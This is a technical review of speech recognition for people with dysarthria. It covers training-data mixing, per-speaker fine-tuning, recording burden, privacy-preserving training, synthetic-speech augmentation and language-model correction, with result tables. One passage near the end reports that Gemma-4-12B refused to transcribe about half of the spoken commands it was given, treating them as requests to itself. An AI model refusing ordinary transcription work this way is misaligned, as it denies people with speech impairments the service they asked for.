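| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 2.4% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 2.4% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 2.4% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 2.6% | 13.6% |

At the best weight, 0.1, the model made 33% fewer errors on disordered speech without making more errors on typical speech. Its average error rate across 18 other languages did not change. The test used 199 new speakers and only phrases absent from the training data, so repeated prompts cannot explain the gain.

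Adding more disordered speech did not always reduce errors. At a weight of 10, the error rate for people with mild impairments was higher than with no added disordered speech. The model probably learned the voices and phrases in Project Euphonia too closely.

The 1% figure may also understate how much disordered speech the model needs to process. If the weights of the other collections added up to one, a weight of 0.1 would mean that about one training example in eleven was disordered, with the same recordings repeated many times. Developers may therefore need relatively few recordings, but they cannot just add them to a large collection and expect the same benefit, although even a weight of 0.01 removed about a quarter of the errors.

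Tobin and colleagues also tested the model on more than 1,500 spontaneous utterances from 29 people, most of them with moderate or severe impairments. It made 26% fewer errors on these. The benefit carried over to natural conversation even though the added training data consisted entirely of prompted phrases, but it was somewhat smaller than on prompted speech.

A later Google experiment supports mixing but used a much weaker recogniser. In *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to process sound.

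| Training | WER on disordered speech | WER on LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech only | 70.9% | 17.1% |
| 30% disordered speech, 70% LibriSpeech | 50.4% | 17.2% |
| The mixture, then disordered speech only | 57.1% | 22.9% |
| The mixture, then reinforcement learning on disordered speech | 41.0% | 20.2% |

Mixing disordered and typical speech in training again helped people with disordered speech, with almost no loss of accuracy for typical speakers. Further ordinary training on disordered speech alone made the model worse for both groups. The last row shows the result of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces transcripts and is rewarded more for those with fewer errors. This worked much better on disordered speech but still raised the error rate on LibriSpeech by three points.

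Both experiments come from Google and use Project Euphonia recordings, which Google cannot share under the participants' consent terms. Other developers could test the idea with SAP's recordings. They would need to train two copies of a general model in the same way, adding disordered speech to only one.

### Are gaps in the training data a cause of the errors?

The Google experiment is the best evidence that training data causes some of the errors on disordered speech. The researchers changed the data but kept the model and training method the same, and these errors fell by a third. Comparisons between different recognisers, such as Whisper and Parakeet, are weaker evidence because the models differ in many ways besides their training data.

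The additional recordings and the main test both contained short phrases about everyday topics, so some of the improvement could come from learning this kind of phrase rather than from learning disordered speech. Measuring how much would require a control that is missing here, a third model trained with 1,000 extra hours of similar phrases from typical speakers. The gain on spontaneous speech suggests, however, that familiar phrases do not explain all of the improvement.

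The results by severity are only limited evidence of what the models learned. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, fine-tuning removed twice the share of errors for the hardest speakers as for the easiest, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned about disordered speech. In the Google experiment, the share was almost the same for mild, moderate and severe impairments, at 32 to 35%. The two studies define severity differently, and neither includes typical speakers recorded with the same prompts.

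Some or all of the errors that remain after training on many speakers could come from too little data or training, rather than from the speech signal. Severely affected speakers are rare in the training data and differ greatly from one another, so a new speaker may sound unlike anyone in it. dys-asr's model was also still improving when training stopped.

Google's results on a smaller, older recogniser show that at least some of the remaining errors are avoidable. On 1,134 selected Euphonia recordings, its WER was 38.2% without disordered speech in its training data, 26.4% after training on many speakers with speech impairments, and 11.3% when a separate model was fine-tuned on each person's voice. Training on other people's speech therefore gave 44% of the improvement that personal models gave. Tobin and colleagues report 64%, but they compare the larger Universal Speech Model with personal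 versions of the older recogniser. Personal versions of a larger model might have made even fewer errors, which would lower the 64% figure.

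## Does each speaker need a personal model?

A personal model is a recogniser fine-tuned on recordings of the person who will use it. Many people with mild dysarthria can do without one, but most people with severe dysarthria need one because models trained on other speakers still make too many errors in transcribing their speech. They may have to record anything from a few minutes to many hours of speech, depending on how severe their dysarthria is and what they want to say.

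### Why speakers with the same diagnosis differ

The same disease can affect different muscles in different people. *Characterizing Dysarthria Diversity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rowe, Gutz and colleagues, 2022) lists five basic types of dysarthria: flaccid (weak muscles), spastic (stiff muscles), ataxic (poor coordination), hypokinetic (reduced movement) and hyperkinetic (involuntary movement). Many patients have a mixture, and within each type, the damage to breathing, voice, resonance, rhythm and articulation varies. ALS also progresses unevenly and at different speeds (*Towards Speech Impairment Prediction in German-Speaking Individuals with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, 2026), which adds to the differences over time.

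Even a detailed clinical test can miss differences that affect speech recognition. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) lists identical scores for two TORGO speakers in all eight categories of such a test, from breathing to tongue movement. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on each speaker separately. The two models got 43% and 38% of words wrong for their own speakers, and the error rates rose to 75% and 68% when the researchers swapped the models.

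One person's speech also varies from day to day. Rowe and colleagues note that people with ataxic dysarthria may pronounce the same sentence differently each time, and that the drug levodopa can improve voice and articulation in Parkinson's disease.

### Which parts of the recogniser to train

Developers usually train a personal model on recordings of the speaker reading sentences from a screen, each stored with its sentence. Fine-tuning works as it does with many speakers, but there is far less data, so a large model can easily memorise the recordings without learning the voice. Developers often reduce this risk by training only part of the model. *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset* (Tomanek and MacDonald, 2021), from Google's Project Euphonia, reports the best results from training the bottom five of the encoder's eight layers and leaving the rest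 of the model unchanged.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a newer way to limit what changes. It keeps the original weights and adds a small correction to selected layers. If W is a layer's table of weights, with d rows and d columns, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training changes only A and B. With d = 1,000 and r = 16, W contains a million numbers, while A and B together contain 32,000.

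*Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026) compared these options on a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. It started from a Whisper large-v3 model already fine-tuned on Hungarian and used 33 minutes of his speech. The feed-forward blocks in the table are the parts of each layer that process one moment at a time, and the attention parts relate moments to each other.

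| What they trained | Numbers trained | File for each speaker | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 29.5% |
| LoRA on decoder attention | 10.5 million | 42 MB | 24.2% |
| LoRA on encoder and decoder attention | 15.7 million | 63 MB | 14.1% |
| The same, plus feed-forward blocks | 28.8 million | 115 MB | 12.1% |
| All decoder weights | 906 million | 3,087 MB | 23.0% |
| All weights | 1,540 million | 3,087 MB | 11.4% |

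Adapting the encoder matters most. Training all 906 million decoder weights helped much less than adding a small LoRA correction to the encoder. Raja and colleagues found the same with eight TORGO speakers. Training only the encoder on each speaker lowered the average WER from 70.9% to 36.5%, and training the decoder as well made no difference. Training only the decoder lowered it to 54.2%. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the trouble dysarthria causes occurs before the decoder produces any words.

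LoRA's small files are useful to a clinic that stores models for hundreds of patients, but for a single user, better accuracy is worth 3 GB of storage.

Personal training can also make a recogniser worse. When Muller and colleagues applied similar LoRA settings to NVIDIA's Parakeet, its CER for the same man rose from 50.6% to 69.1%, and Canary got stuck repeating phrases. They had not tuned the settings for these two models, so other settings might have worked. Anyone building a personal model should test it on recordings kept out of training before relying on it.

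### Better than human listeners

Project Euphonia showed in 2021 that personal models could transcribe disordered speech more accurately than expert listeners. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) trained a personal model for each of 432 people who had recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median WER was 4.6%, compared with 31% for a recogniser trained on typical speech. For people with severe impairments, the median WER on home-device commands fell from about 89% to 13%. Three speech professionals transcribed 30 recordings from each speaker and on average made more errors than the personal models, especially when the impairment was severe. But each model had trained on hundreds of phrases from its speaker, an advantage the listeners probably lacked.

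Continuous speech is harder to recognise than short phrases. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf recognisers on read and spontaneous continuous speech from one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. Both the recognisers and human listeners got more than 70% of the words wrong on average. After fine-tuning on the speaker's own recordings, the recognisers made fewer errors than the listeners, but their WER stayed above 23%.

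The recording must therefore have contained much more information than the listeners could use. Guessing from context is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the off-the-shelf recognisers could already do that. Fine-tuning may have taught the models some of the speaker's favourite words and phrases, but it cannot restore sounds that are missing from the audio. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because some may come from indistinguishable sounds and others from too little training. Zhang and colleagues write that spontaneous speech and long read sentences particularly need more work.

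*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes the same effect in everyday life. Paulo Condado has cerebral palsy, and most strangers have great difficulty understanding him. Fernando Lobo could not follow his questions when they first met more than 25 years ago, but now understands him almost perfectly. Condado and Lobo suggest that a recogniser can learn any voice that a familiar listener can understand. This is plausible, but one successful case cannot establish it.

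### How much speech does a person have to record?

The amount of recorded speech a personal model needs depends mainly on the severity of the speaker's disorder. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) trained personal models for 195 Euphonia speakers with different numbers of recorded phrases. They set a target WER of 15% for home commands, because Google Assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly at that level. The table gives the share of speakers who reached the target.

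| Severity | No recordings | 10 phrases | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (69 people) | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate (62) | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe (49) | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Fifty phrases are less than four minutes of speech, and 250 are about 18 minutes. The median speaker had recorded 1,788 phrases, or 2.1 hours. A few minutes are usually enough for someone with a mild impairment. For someone with a severe impairment, ten phrases made no useful difference, and three in ten people missed the target even with all their recordings.

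Conversation is harder to recognise than commands. With all their recordings, only 52% of the severely affected speakers reached a WER of 20% on conversational phrases. Both results probably overstate how well the method works for people who tire easily, since the study included only people who had managed more than 1,000 recordings. But the starting recogniser dates from 2021, and more people would reach the target with a current one without recording anything.

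Training on prompted phrases also reduced errors on spontaneous speech. For 15 people who talked about a topic of their choice, training on 50 recorded phrases cut errors by an average of 34%, 250 phrases by 45%, and all the phrases they had recorded by 56%.

More recent cases confirm that a few minutes of training speech help but are not enough when dysarthria is severe. For the Hungarian speaker, five minutes of speech reduced the CER from 29.5% to 22.5%, ten minutes to 18.9% and thirty minutes to 14.2%, and it was still falling. Condado recorded 3 hours and 22 minutes of his own Portuguese sentences and used them to fine-tune Whisper large-v3 with LoRA. His WER fell from 30.4% to 12.4% on 100 new sentences that Lobo had written without seeing the training sentences. Both results come from read speech in quiet conditions, and Condado and Lobo report that the Portuguese model does noticeably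 worse in noisy places.

Tobin and Tomanek cite a figure of four to seven hours to record 1,500 phrases, which yield about two hours of audio. Someone who needs only a limited set of phrases may be able to avoid most of this work. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (Yee, Lea and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that needs only small amounts of speech and compares new speech with the person's own recorded examples of each phrase.

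### What 92 hours of one voice can achieve

The largest set of recordings from one person in these studies comes from a German speaker whose dysarthria was caused by a brain disease due to the JC virus. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports that this person read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours. The speaker said that recording would have been impossible anywhere else because it took great effort and long breaks. The researchers then put a personal version of Whisper large-v3 into a phone app that displays the transcript and can read it aloud. The speaker used the app in everyday life and corrected its errors, which added 8.8 hours of recordings.

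| Training speech | WER on fairy tales | WER on app recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All the training stories (89.8 hours) | – | 7.8% |
| Stories and app recordings (98.6 hours) | 9.7% | – |

On fairy tales, the first 1.4 hours brought 95% of the total improvement. After 22.5 hours, the next 76 hours removed only one more percentage point. Huber and colleagues therefore consider 22.5 hours a good compromise between effort and accuracy.

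On the app recordings, by contrast, more than a third of the words were still wrong after 1.4 hours of training, and going from 22.5 to 89.8 hours halved the error rate to 7.8%. A short set of read stories is evidently enough to train the model to recognise more read stories, but everyday speech takes much more data. The 7.8% may be too low, because the reference transcripts are the app's own output as corrected by the speaker, and any mistake the speaker overlooked counts as correct.

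At the pace Tobin and Tomanek cite, 22.5 hours of audio would take roughly 45 to 80 hours of work. Few people could manage that, and the study does not show that others would need as much. Condado reached an error rate of 12.4% with less than three and a half hours of audio, but his speech was much easier for Whisper to recognize to begin with.

The starting model and training method also mattered. Training with LoRA led to 15 to 39% more errors than full fine-tuning on the same recordings. Huber and colleagues suspect that LoRA's small correction could not capture speech so different from Whisper's training data. Muller and colleagues' results suggest that applying LoRA to more parts of the model might prevent some of these extra errors. A good score before personal training is a poor guide to which model will work best afterwards. Qwen3-ASR had beaten Whisper off the shelf on the SAP recordings,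 but it still had a WER of about 14% on the fairy tales after training on all the available speech.

### Can other people's recordings reduce the work?

Raja and colleagues tried to reduce the number of recordings needed from each user by training in two steps. They fine-tuned Whisper first on other TORGO speakers with dysarthria, then on the intended user. With 128 recordings from the user, the two-step model had an average WER of 36.43%. A model fine-tuned only on the user's speech needed 256 recordings to reach 36.99%. The test sentences did not occur in any speaker's training data.

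The advantage is less certain when people have more recordings. These are the average results with all available recordings and only the encoder trained:

| Training | WER |
|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 70.9% |
| Other speakers with dysarthria | 49.3% |
| The user only | 36.5% |
| Other speakers, then the user (average) | 36.5% |
| Other speakers, then the user (best model for each person) | 32.6% |

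Raja and colleagues emphasise the last figure. They trained seven two-step models for each person, using different combinations of other speakers, and that figure includes only the model that did best on each person's test. Someone building a single model should expect a result closer to the average, which is no better than purely personal training. If the figure for 128 recordings also depends on picking the best model, the real saving is less than half.

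It still makes sense that recordings from other speakers would help most when personal recordings are scarce. But the first step used only six other people, and collections such as SAP now include hundreds. Repeating the experiment with a larger group would show much more clearly how far shared training can replace personal recordings.

The speaker with the clearest speech gained almost nothing from the personal or two-step models. Off-the-shelf Whisper got 7.1% of this person's words wrong, the personal model 6.6%, and the average two-step model 9.1%.

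### When speech changes

A personal model can become outdated within months if the disease progresses. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) followed four people with ALS, one of whom went from mild to profound dysarthria in less than a year. Models trained on the earliest recordings made more and more errors. For one person, the personal model became almost as inaccurate as a recogniser trained only on typical speech, and slightly less accurate than one trained on many other people with speech impairments.

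Two of the four had enough recordings to compare remedies. Replacing all the early recordings with the same number from the latest stage lowered WER by 20 to 39 percentage points for one person and 16 to 20 for the other (95% intervals). Replacing only half, so that the model trained on both old and new speech, lowered it by 14 to 32 and 10 to 15 points. The old recordings did no harm, but making more of them early on would not have prepared the model for later speech. Tomanek and colleagues selected people whose speech had clearly declined, so other people with ALS may not need new recordings as often.

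People then need fresh recordings just when speaking has become most tiring. An app that stores corrections, like the one in the German study, could collect the recordings during normal use. If recording is no longer possible, a model trained on many speakers may be the better choice.

Fatigue and medication can change speech within a day. *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on communication aids, says the same about the needs of people with ALS. Rowe and colleagues suggest recording the same sentences at different times, so that the model learns a person's tired voice as well as their rested one. They offer this as clinical advice and did not test it. If a person records only in the morning, when speaking is easiest, the model may fail in the evening.

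### Keeping the recordings private

A recording of disordered speech can reveal who someone is and that they are ill. European data protection law applies stricter rules to health data, as Condado and Lobo point out. They avoided the problem by training and running the model on Condado's own desktop computer. His phone sends each recording to the computer over an encrypted connection and speaks the result in a synthetic voice. The delay averages 1.85 seconds when both devices are on the same local network. The German app sends recordings to a cloud server, which is fast, but users need an internet connection and must trust whoever runs the server.

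Local training cannot draw on other patients' recordings, however. Federated learning tries to combine privacy with shared training. Each person's device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting weights to a server. If device j has nⱼ recordings and weights wⱼ, the server calculates the average

w̄ = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

and sends it back for another round. Zhong and colleagues added a personal element in 2026. All speakers share the lower layers, but each gets their own average of the upper layers, in which speakers with similar models or similar-sounding speech count for more.

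They simulated this with the 16 UASpeech speakers who have dysarthria. The personal element lowered WER from 31.5% to 30.4%. Pooling all the recordings on one server gave 28.9%, or 27.7% with small personal additions to the model. Keeping recordings private therefore raised WER by about three percentage points on average, but the increase varied widely with intelligibility. For speakers with very low intelligibility, WER was 69.0% with federated learning and 59.5% with pooled recordings and personal additions. For those with high intelligibility, the two methods gave about the same WER.

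The test used single words, many of which also occurred in training, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the system would recognize conversation. Zhong and colleagues also argue that it would be very hard to reconstruct what someone said from the data their devices share, but they did not attempt an attack to test this.

### Can people with dementia make such recordings?

People with mild or moderate dementia can manage short, supervised sessions like those in the German memory clinics and the Alexa study. Recording at home for a personal model is harder, because they have to start each recording, read the sentence as written and return to the task many times. Some of the older people in the earlier studies seem to have had trouble even with a wake word or a record button.

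Correcting transcripts in an app may be harder still, because users have to remember what they said. A relative or carer could help, but may not always know what the person meant.

Read sentences also lack the word-finding pauses, unfinished sentences and gradual loss of vocabulary that occur in dementia, so a recogniser can learn someone's voice and pace from them but not these features of their speech. *PersonaDrift* (2025) studies such changes using simulated users of a reminder system, based on interviews with people who have dementia. Real conversations recorded over months would be more useful for training a recogniser, though someone other than the speaker would have to transcribe them.

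Methods that need no separate recording sessions may suit this group better. Adapting the recogniser while it transcribes needs no effort from the speaker, but the gain on DementiaBank was small. Another option is to record people during something they already do, as Akinrintoyo and colleagues did during therapy exercises.

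## Can synthetic speech or language models replace missing recordings?

Synthetic speech can make up for some of the missing recordings, but in most direct comparisons a recogniser trained on real disordered speech makes fewer errors. Language models can correct some of the remaining errors, but because they rely on how likely words are, they sometimes replace an unusual sentence with a common one that the speaker did not mean.

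### Four ways to make more training speech

Data augmentation means making extra training material by altering recordings or synthesising speech. The simplest method changes the speed. If x(t) is the sound at time t, the altered copy is

y(t) = x(αt)

Slowing a recording to 0.9 times its original speed stretches one second of speech to 1.11 seconds and lowers every frequency by 10%. The words stay the same, so the original transcript still fits. In *Investigation of Data Augmentation Techniques for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Geng, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a recogniser on UASpeech, a collection of single-word recordings, and measured a word error rate (WER) of 31.5% for its 16 speakers with dysarthria. When they added a slower and a faster copy of each dysarthric training recording, WER fell to 29.8%.

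The second method imitates a different vocal tract, the tube from the vocal folds to the lips. A longer tube has lower resonances. The software therefore stretches or squeezes the spectrum X along the frequency axis and leaves the timing alone:

Y(f) = X(αf)

With α = 1.1, a resonance at 1,100 hertz moves down to 1,000. In the same experiment, warping the spectrum lowered WER from 31.5% to 30.0%. But neither method changed WER much for the speakers who were hardest to understand. It was 69.8% without augmentation, 68.4% with the speed changes and 70.0% with the warped spectrum.

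Geng and colleagues trained their recogniser from scratch, so any added variety could help it a lot. Models already trained on large amounts of audio may gain less. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Pre-trained ASR System Fine-tuning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned two such models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, on UASpeech. Adding speed-changed copies lowered WER from 22.3% to 21.4% for Wav2Vec2 but raised it from 21.1% to 22.0% for HuBERT.

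Their paper also tests the third method, which converts typical speech to sound dysarthric. The researchers paired recordings of the same word by a typical speaker and a speaker with dysarthria, and stretched the typical recording to match the other's length. They trained one network, the generator, to alter the typical recording's spectrogram, and a second network to distinguish the result from real dysarthric speech. They adjusted each network when the other succeeded, until the generator could produce convincing imitations of that one speaker.

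| Training speech for Wav2Vec2 | WER |
|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 22.3% |
| Plus speed-changed dysarthric speech | 21.4% |
| Plus typical speech, slowed to each speaker's pace | 20.7% |
| The same, but converted by the generator as well | 20.2% |

The conversion itself accounts for only half a point of the two-point gain. Part of the rest probably comes from vocabulary, because about 39% of the words in the UASpeech test are missing from its training recordings but were included in the added typical speech. In an older type of recogniser, converted speech without those words raised WER from 27.2% to 28.1%, while converted speech that included them lowered it to 23.6%. This is useful for a device with a fixed list of commands, because healthy volunteers can record the missing words, but it is weaker evidence that the conversion helps a recogniser handle dysarthric speech.

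The fourth method synthesises dysarthric speech from text, so it can produce sentences that nobody has recorded. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation*, adapted an existing speech synthesiser to the TORGO recordings. They control it with two sets of numbers, s for the sound of a voice and p for one patient's way of articulating, and simply add them:

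h = s + p

The synthesiser can then generate speech from any text with one person's voice and another person's dysarthria. To separate voice from dysarthria, the researchers trained s so that a classifier could not detect from it whether the speaker had dysarthria.

They fine-tuned the medium version of Whisper on TORGO, leaving out the test speaker each time. For the four speakers they class as severe, WER averaged 41% with real recordings alone. It fell to 29% when they added a fifth as much synthetic speech as real speech, and to 22% when they added an equal amount. Without the step that separates voice from articulation, the same amount of synthetic speech lowered WER only to 34%, so training on each kind of dysarthria in many voices seems to matter.

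This gain is far larger than those from the other three methods, but part of it may come from repeated sentences. TORGO's speakers read many of the same prompts, so the model may have been trained on the test sentences even when the test speaker's recordings were left out.

### Training on cloned voices alone

In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether cloned speech could replace real recordings. They gave a general voice-cloning program one sentence, about seven seconds of audio, from each TORGO speaker with dysarthria. The program generated thousands of audiobook sentences in the cloned voices, and the researchers removed any that also occurred in the tests. They fine-tuned Whisper medium on the cloned speech, on real TORGO recordings, or on both, and tested it on real speech. The severity labels are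 theirs.

| Speakers | No fine-tuning | Real | Cloned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (1) | 82.3% | 60.2% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Moderate to severe (3) | 54.7% | 42.2% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 23.8% | 27.0% | 33.3% | 30.2% |
| Mild (3) | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| All (8) | 31.6% | 24.4% | 26.0% | 25.1% |

Seven seconds of speech per person produced more than three quarters of the improvement that real recordings did. With only eight speakers, the differences between the last three columns could easily be due to chance. Recognition got worse for the moderate speaker after every kind of training, and was worst after training on cloned speech alone.

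WER was lowest with 15 hours of cloned speech and rose to 28.4% with 50 hours, probably because the model began to learn the quirks of the cloning program.

Singh and colleagues also tested the models on 500 sentences read by 58 people from the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP). The model fine-tuned on cloned speech had a WER of 12.8%, compared with 14.4% for the one fine-tuned on real recordings and 14.5% without any fine-tuning. For the speakers with cerebral palsy, the condition of most TORGO speakers, WER fell from 54.7% to 41.6%. The researchers credit the greater variety of the cloned sentences. Those sentences may also have helped because they come from audiobooks and so are closer to the SAP test sentences, which come from novels. Training a third model on the same audiobook sentences in healthy voices would show how much the dysarthric voices contributed.

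*Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* reports that, for one Hungarian man, combining real dysarthric speech with synthetic dysarthric speech gave the lowest error rates. Replacing the synthetic speech with recordings he made before his illness generally did not help, so in his case more speech in the right voice was not enough.

### Good results on synthetic speech may not carry over

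A recogniser can transcribe synthetic speech very well and still transcribe real people poorly. *CANDOR*, a multilingual collection of dysarthric speech, therefore reports results on synthetic and real speech separately. It combines 61 collections in 17 languages, with 1,179 hours of speech from 2,057 speakers counted as dysarthric, 1,236 of them from SAP. Because most of these languages have so little recorded dysarthric speech, the developers generated another 944 hours artificially for training.

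Their Mandarin recogniser got 4.7% of characters wrong on synthetic speech kept out of training, and 33.7% on real dysarthric speech. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only seven speakers, one of whom contributed nearly three quarters of the recordings. Its 95% interval runs from 17% to 60%, but even the low end is more than three times the error rate on synthetic speech.

The likely reason is that the same program produced both the training speech and the synthetic test. A synthesiser turns text into sound fairly regularly. For instance, it may always blur a certain consonant to the same degree, whereas a person blurs it more when tired or at the end of a long phrase. A recogniser that learns these regularities will do well on anything else the program produces. The synthetic test was also easier in other ways, since its voices came from 20 healthy people and its sentences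 were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of synthesis alone.

In a second stage of the Mandarin training, the developers added speech synthesised from text. The error rate fell by 3.3 percentage points on the synthetic test but rose by 0.1 points on real speech, a change indistinguishable from zero. The data cannot rule out an increase of up to 1.5 points on real speech. In Hungarian, the result on the synthetic test improved by 15.8 points, but there is no test on real speech to compare it with.

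CANDOR does not compare the same model trained with and without synthetic speech, so its results do not contradict the gains on TORGO, which were measured on real speech. They do mean that a developer who reports only a test on synthetic speech has shown very little about how well a system recognizes patients' speech. CANDOR cites an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which synthetic speech cut WER on TORGO from 60% to 17% but left it at 96% or more on other collections.

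### Languages with no dysarthric recordings

Synthetic speech is most tempting where nothing else exists. Li, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inclusive ASR*, trained a voice converter on English dysarthric speech and used it to alter ordinary recordings in Spanish, Italian and Tamil. They then fine-tuned a multilingual CTC recogniser on the ordinary and converted recordings together. These are the character error rates on real recordings, which include healthy speakers:

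| Test | Ordinary speech only | With converted speech |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish words | 43.0% | 27.0% |
| Spanish sentences | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Italian words | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Italian sentences | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Tamil words | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| Tamil sentences | 42.8% | 34.1% |

Changing the speed or tempo helped much less and often did harm. The converted speech also helped healthy speakers, whose error rate on Tamil words fell from 14.6% to 6.6%, so some of the gain is not specific to dysarthria. For severely affected Tamil speakers, 83% of characters in sentences were still wrong.

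The baseline contains no dysarthric speech in any of the three languages, so the experiment cannot show what the converted speech would add to real recordings. Native listeners also thought the converted speech hardly sounded like their language. For Spanish, they rated it 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.5 for speed-changed recordings. A converter trained on English may add some features of English to the speech along with the dysarthria.

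### Combining both remedies after oral cancer

Folkertsma, Tienkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer*, tried several kinds of augmentation and then had a language model correct the output. They tested each of 11 Dutch patients with a model trained on the others, on sentences absent from the training data. Surgery on the tongue or jaw blurs articulation but usually spares the voice, so the results may not apply fully to dysarthria.

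The baseline used about 2.9 hours of real patients' speech. The researchers added to this either slowed speech from healthy speakers, patients' speech with a warped spectrum, patients' speech converted to healthy voices, or new sentences from a speech synthesiser. They then gave GPT-4o each transcript with a short note that the speaker had a speech disorder, and asked it to correct the transcript. The cells show WER before and after this correction.

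| Training | MMS (CTC) | Whisper, all weights trained | Whisper, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.5 → 35.3% | 21.7 → 20.7% | 21.7 → 20.7% |
| Patients' recordings | 36.1 → 21.0% | 19.6 → 15.5% | 16.3 → 13.2% |
| Plus speed change | 36.0 → 19.7% | 19.5 → 15.3% | 16.3 → 13.9% |
| Plus warped spectrum | 36.2 → 18.8% | 19.8 → 15.3% | 16.1 → 13.2% |
| Plus converted voices | 36.4 → 19.8% | 19.7 → 15.3% | 16.3 → 13.4% |
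| Plus synthesised sentences | 32.7 → 18.2% | 17.3 → 13.8% | 16.4 → 13.3% |

Before correction, only the synthesised sentences made a clear difference, and only for two of the three models. The synthesiser was trained on typical speech, so it probably helped mainly by adding new wording. The fine-tuning method mattered at least as much. Whisper with LoRA, which trains a small update to the model's weights, did better without synthetic speech than fully fine-tuned Whisper did with it.

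GPT-4o helped the CTC model most, since that model often produces nonexistent words, which a language model can easily detect. It hardly helped Whisper before fine-tuning. Folkertsma and colleagues suggest that transcripts with fewer errors are easier to correct, but fine-tuning lowered Whisper's WER by only about two points. Alternatively, off-the-shelf Whisper may have already replaced unclear words with plausible ones, which a corrector working only from the text cannot detect.

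The measured gains from correction may also be too high, because 16 of the 46 test sentences come from two standard speech-test texts that a language model may have memorized. One is the fable "The North Wind and the Sun", which phoneticians use around the world. GPT-3.5, a much older model, corrected about as well as GPT-4o, so it is doubtful that a stronger language model would achieve much more from the text alone.

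### Choosing among a recogniser's candidates

A corrector has more information if it is given several candidate transcripts. *Exploring Generative Error Correction for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, entered in the 2025 SAP Challenge. Whisper produces its 20 most probable transcripts. The software keeps the best one and picks four more that differ as much as possible from it and from each other. A language model, fine-tuned on such lists and the correct transcripts, then writes the final version.

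In one case the speaker said "My favorite pet is the one that sits on my lap". Whisper ranked "My favorite play is the one that's set on Monday" first and the correct transcription second, and the language model selected the correct one. The recording contained enough information to produce the right sentence, so the error was in Whisper's ranking.

The average benefit was much smaller than this example suggests. The table shows WER before and after correction by the smaller of two language models.

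| Recogniser | Development set | First hidden test | Second hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, off the shelf | 11.6 → 7.9% | 11.4 → 11.0% | 14.5 → 13.9% |
| Whisper large-v2, fine-tuned | 7.2 → 6.4% | 10.9 → 10.7% | 13.0 → 12.9% |

Correction by a language model removed a third of the off-the-shelf recogniser's errors on the development set, but only about 4% on the hidden tests. The language model had probably learned to restore the training prompts from garbled versions, and the hidden tests exclude those prompts. For the fine-tuned recogniser, correction brought almost no gain on new sentences.

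On the 130 single-word recordings in the development set, correction left WER unchanged at 63.1%. The system turned "football" into "What law?", "tape" into "Hey" and "Birmingham" into "Lonnie Hill". A single word gives the corrector no context for choosing among the five candidates, and if all five are wrong, it can only guess. Whisper and the language model had also learned mostly from longer text, so they tended to turn a word into a phrase. This matters to people who find longer phrases too tiring and speak in single words instead.

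### Telling the model about the speaker

Audio-language models, which accept sound and written instructions together, could in principle use a description of the speaker in place of recordings. But Moure and colleagues found that including a diagnosis or clinical profile in the prompt barely helped any of the ten models they tested and made several worse. Alsayegh and Masood's prompts similarly did little beyond reducing language switching.

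The extra text can mislead a model. Some outputs got stuck in repetitions that resembled the disfluencies described in the profile. When given a clinical profile, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe 52% of the commands meant for a voice assistant because it treated them as requests to itself.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral-Small on SAP recordings and tested it on speakers not in the training data. WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7% when the model trained on sound alone. A version that also trained with clinical profiles reached 6.6% with a profile and 6.7% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the recordings, though repeated prompts may account for some of it.

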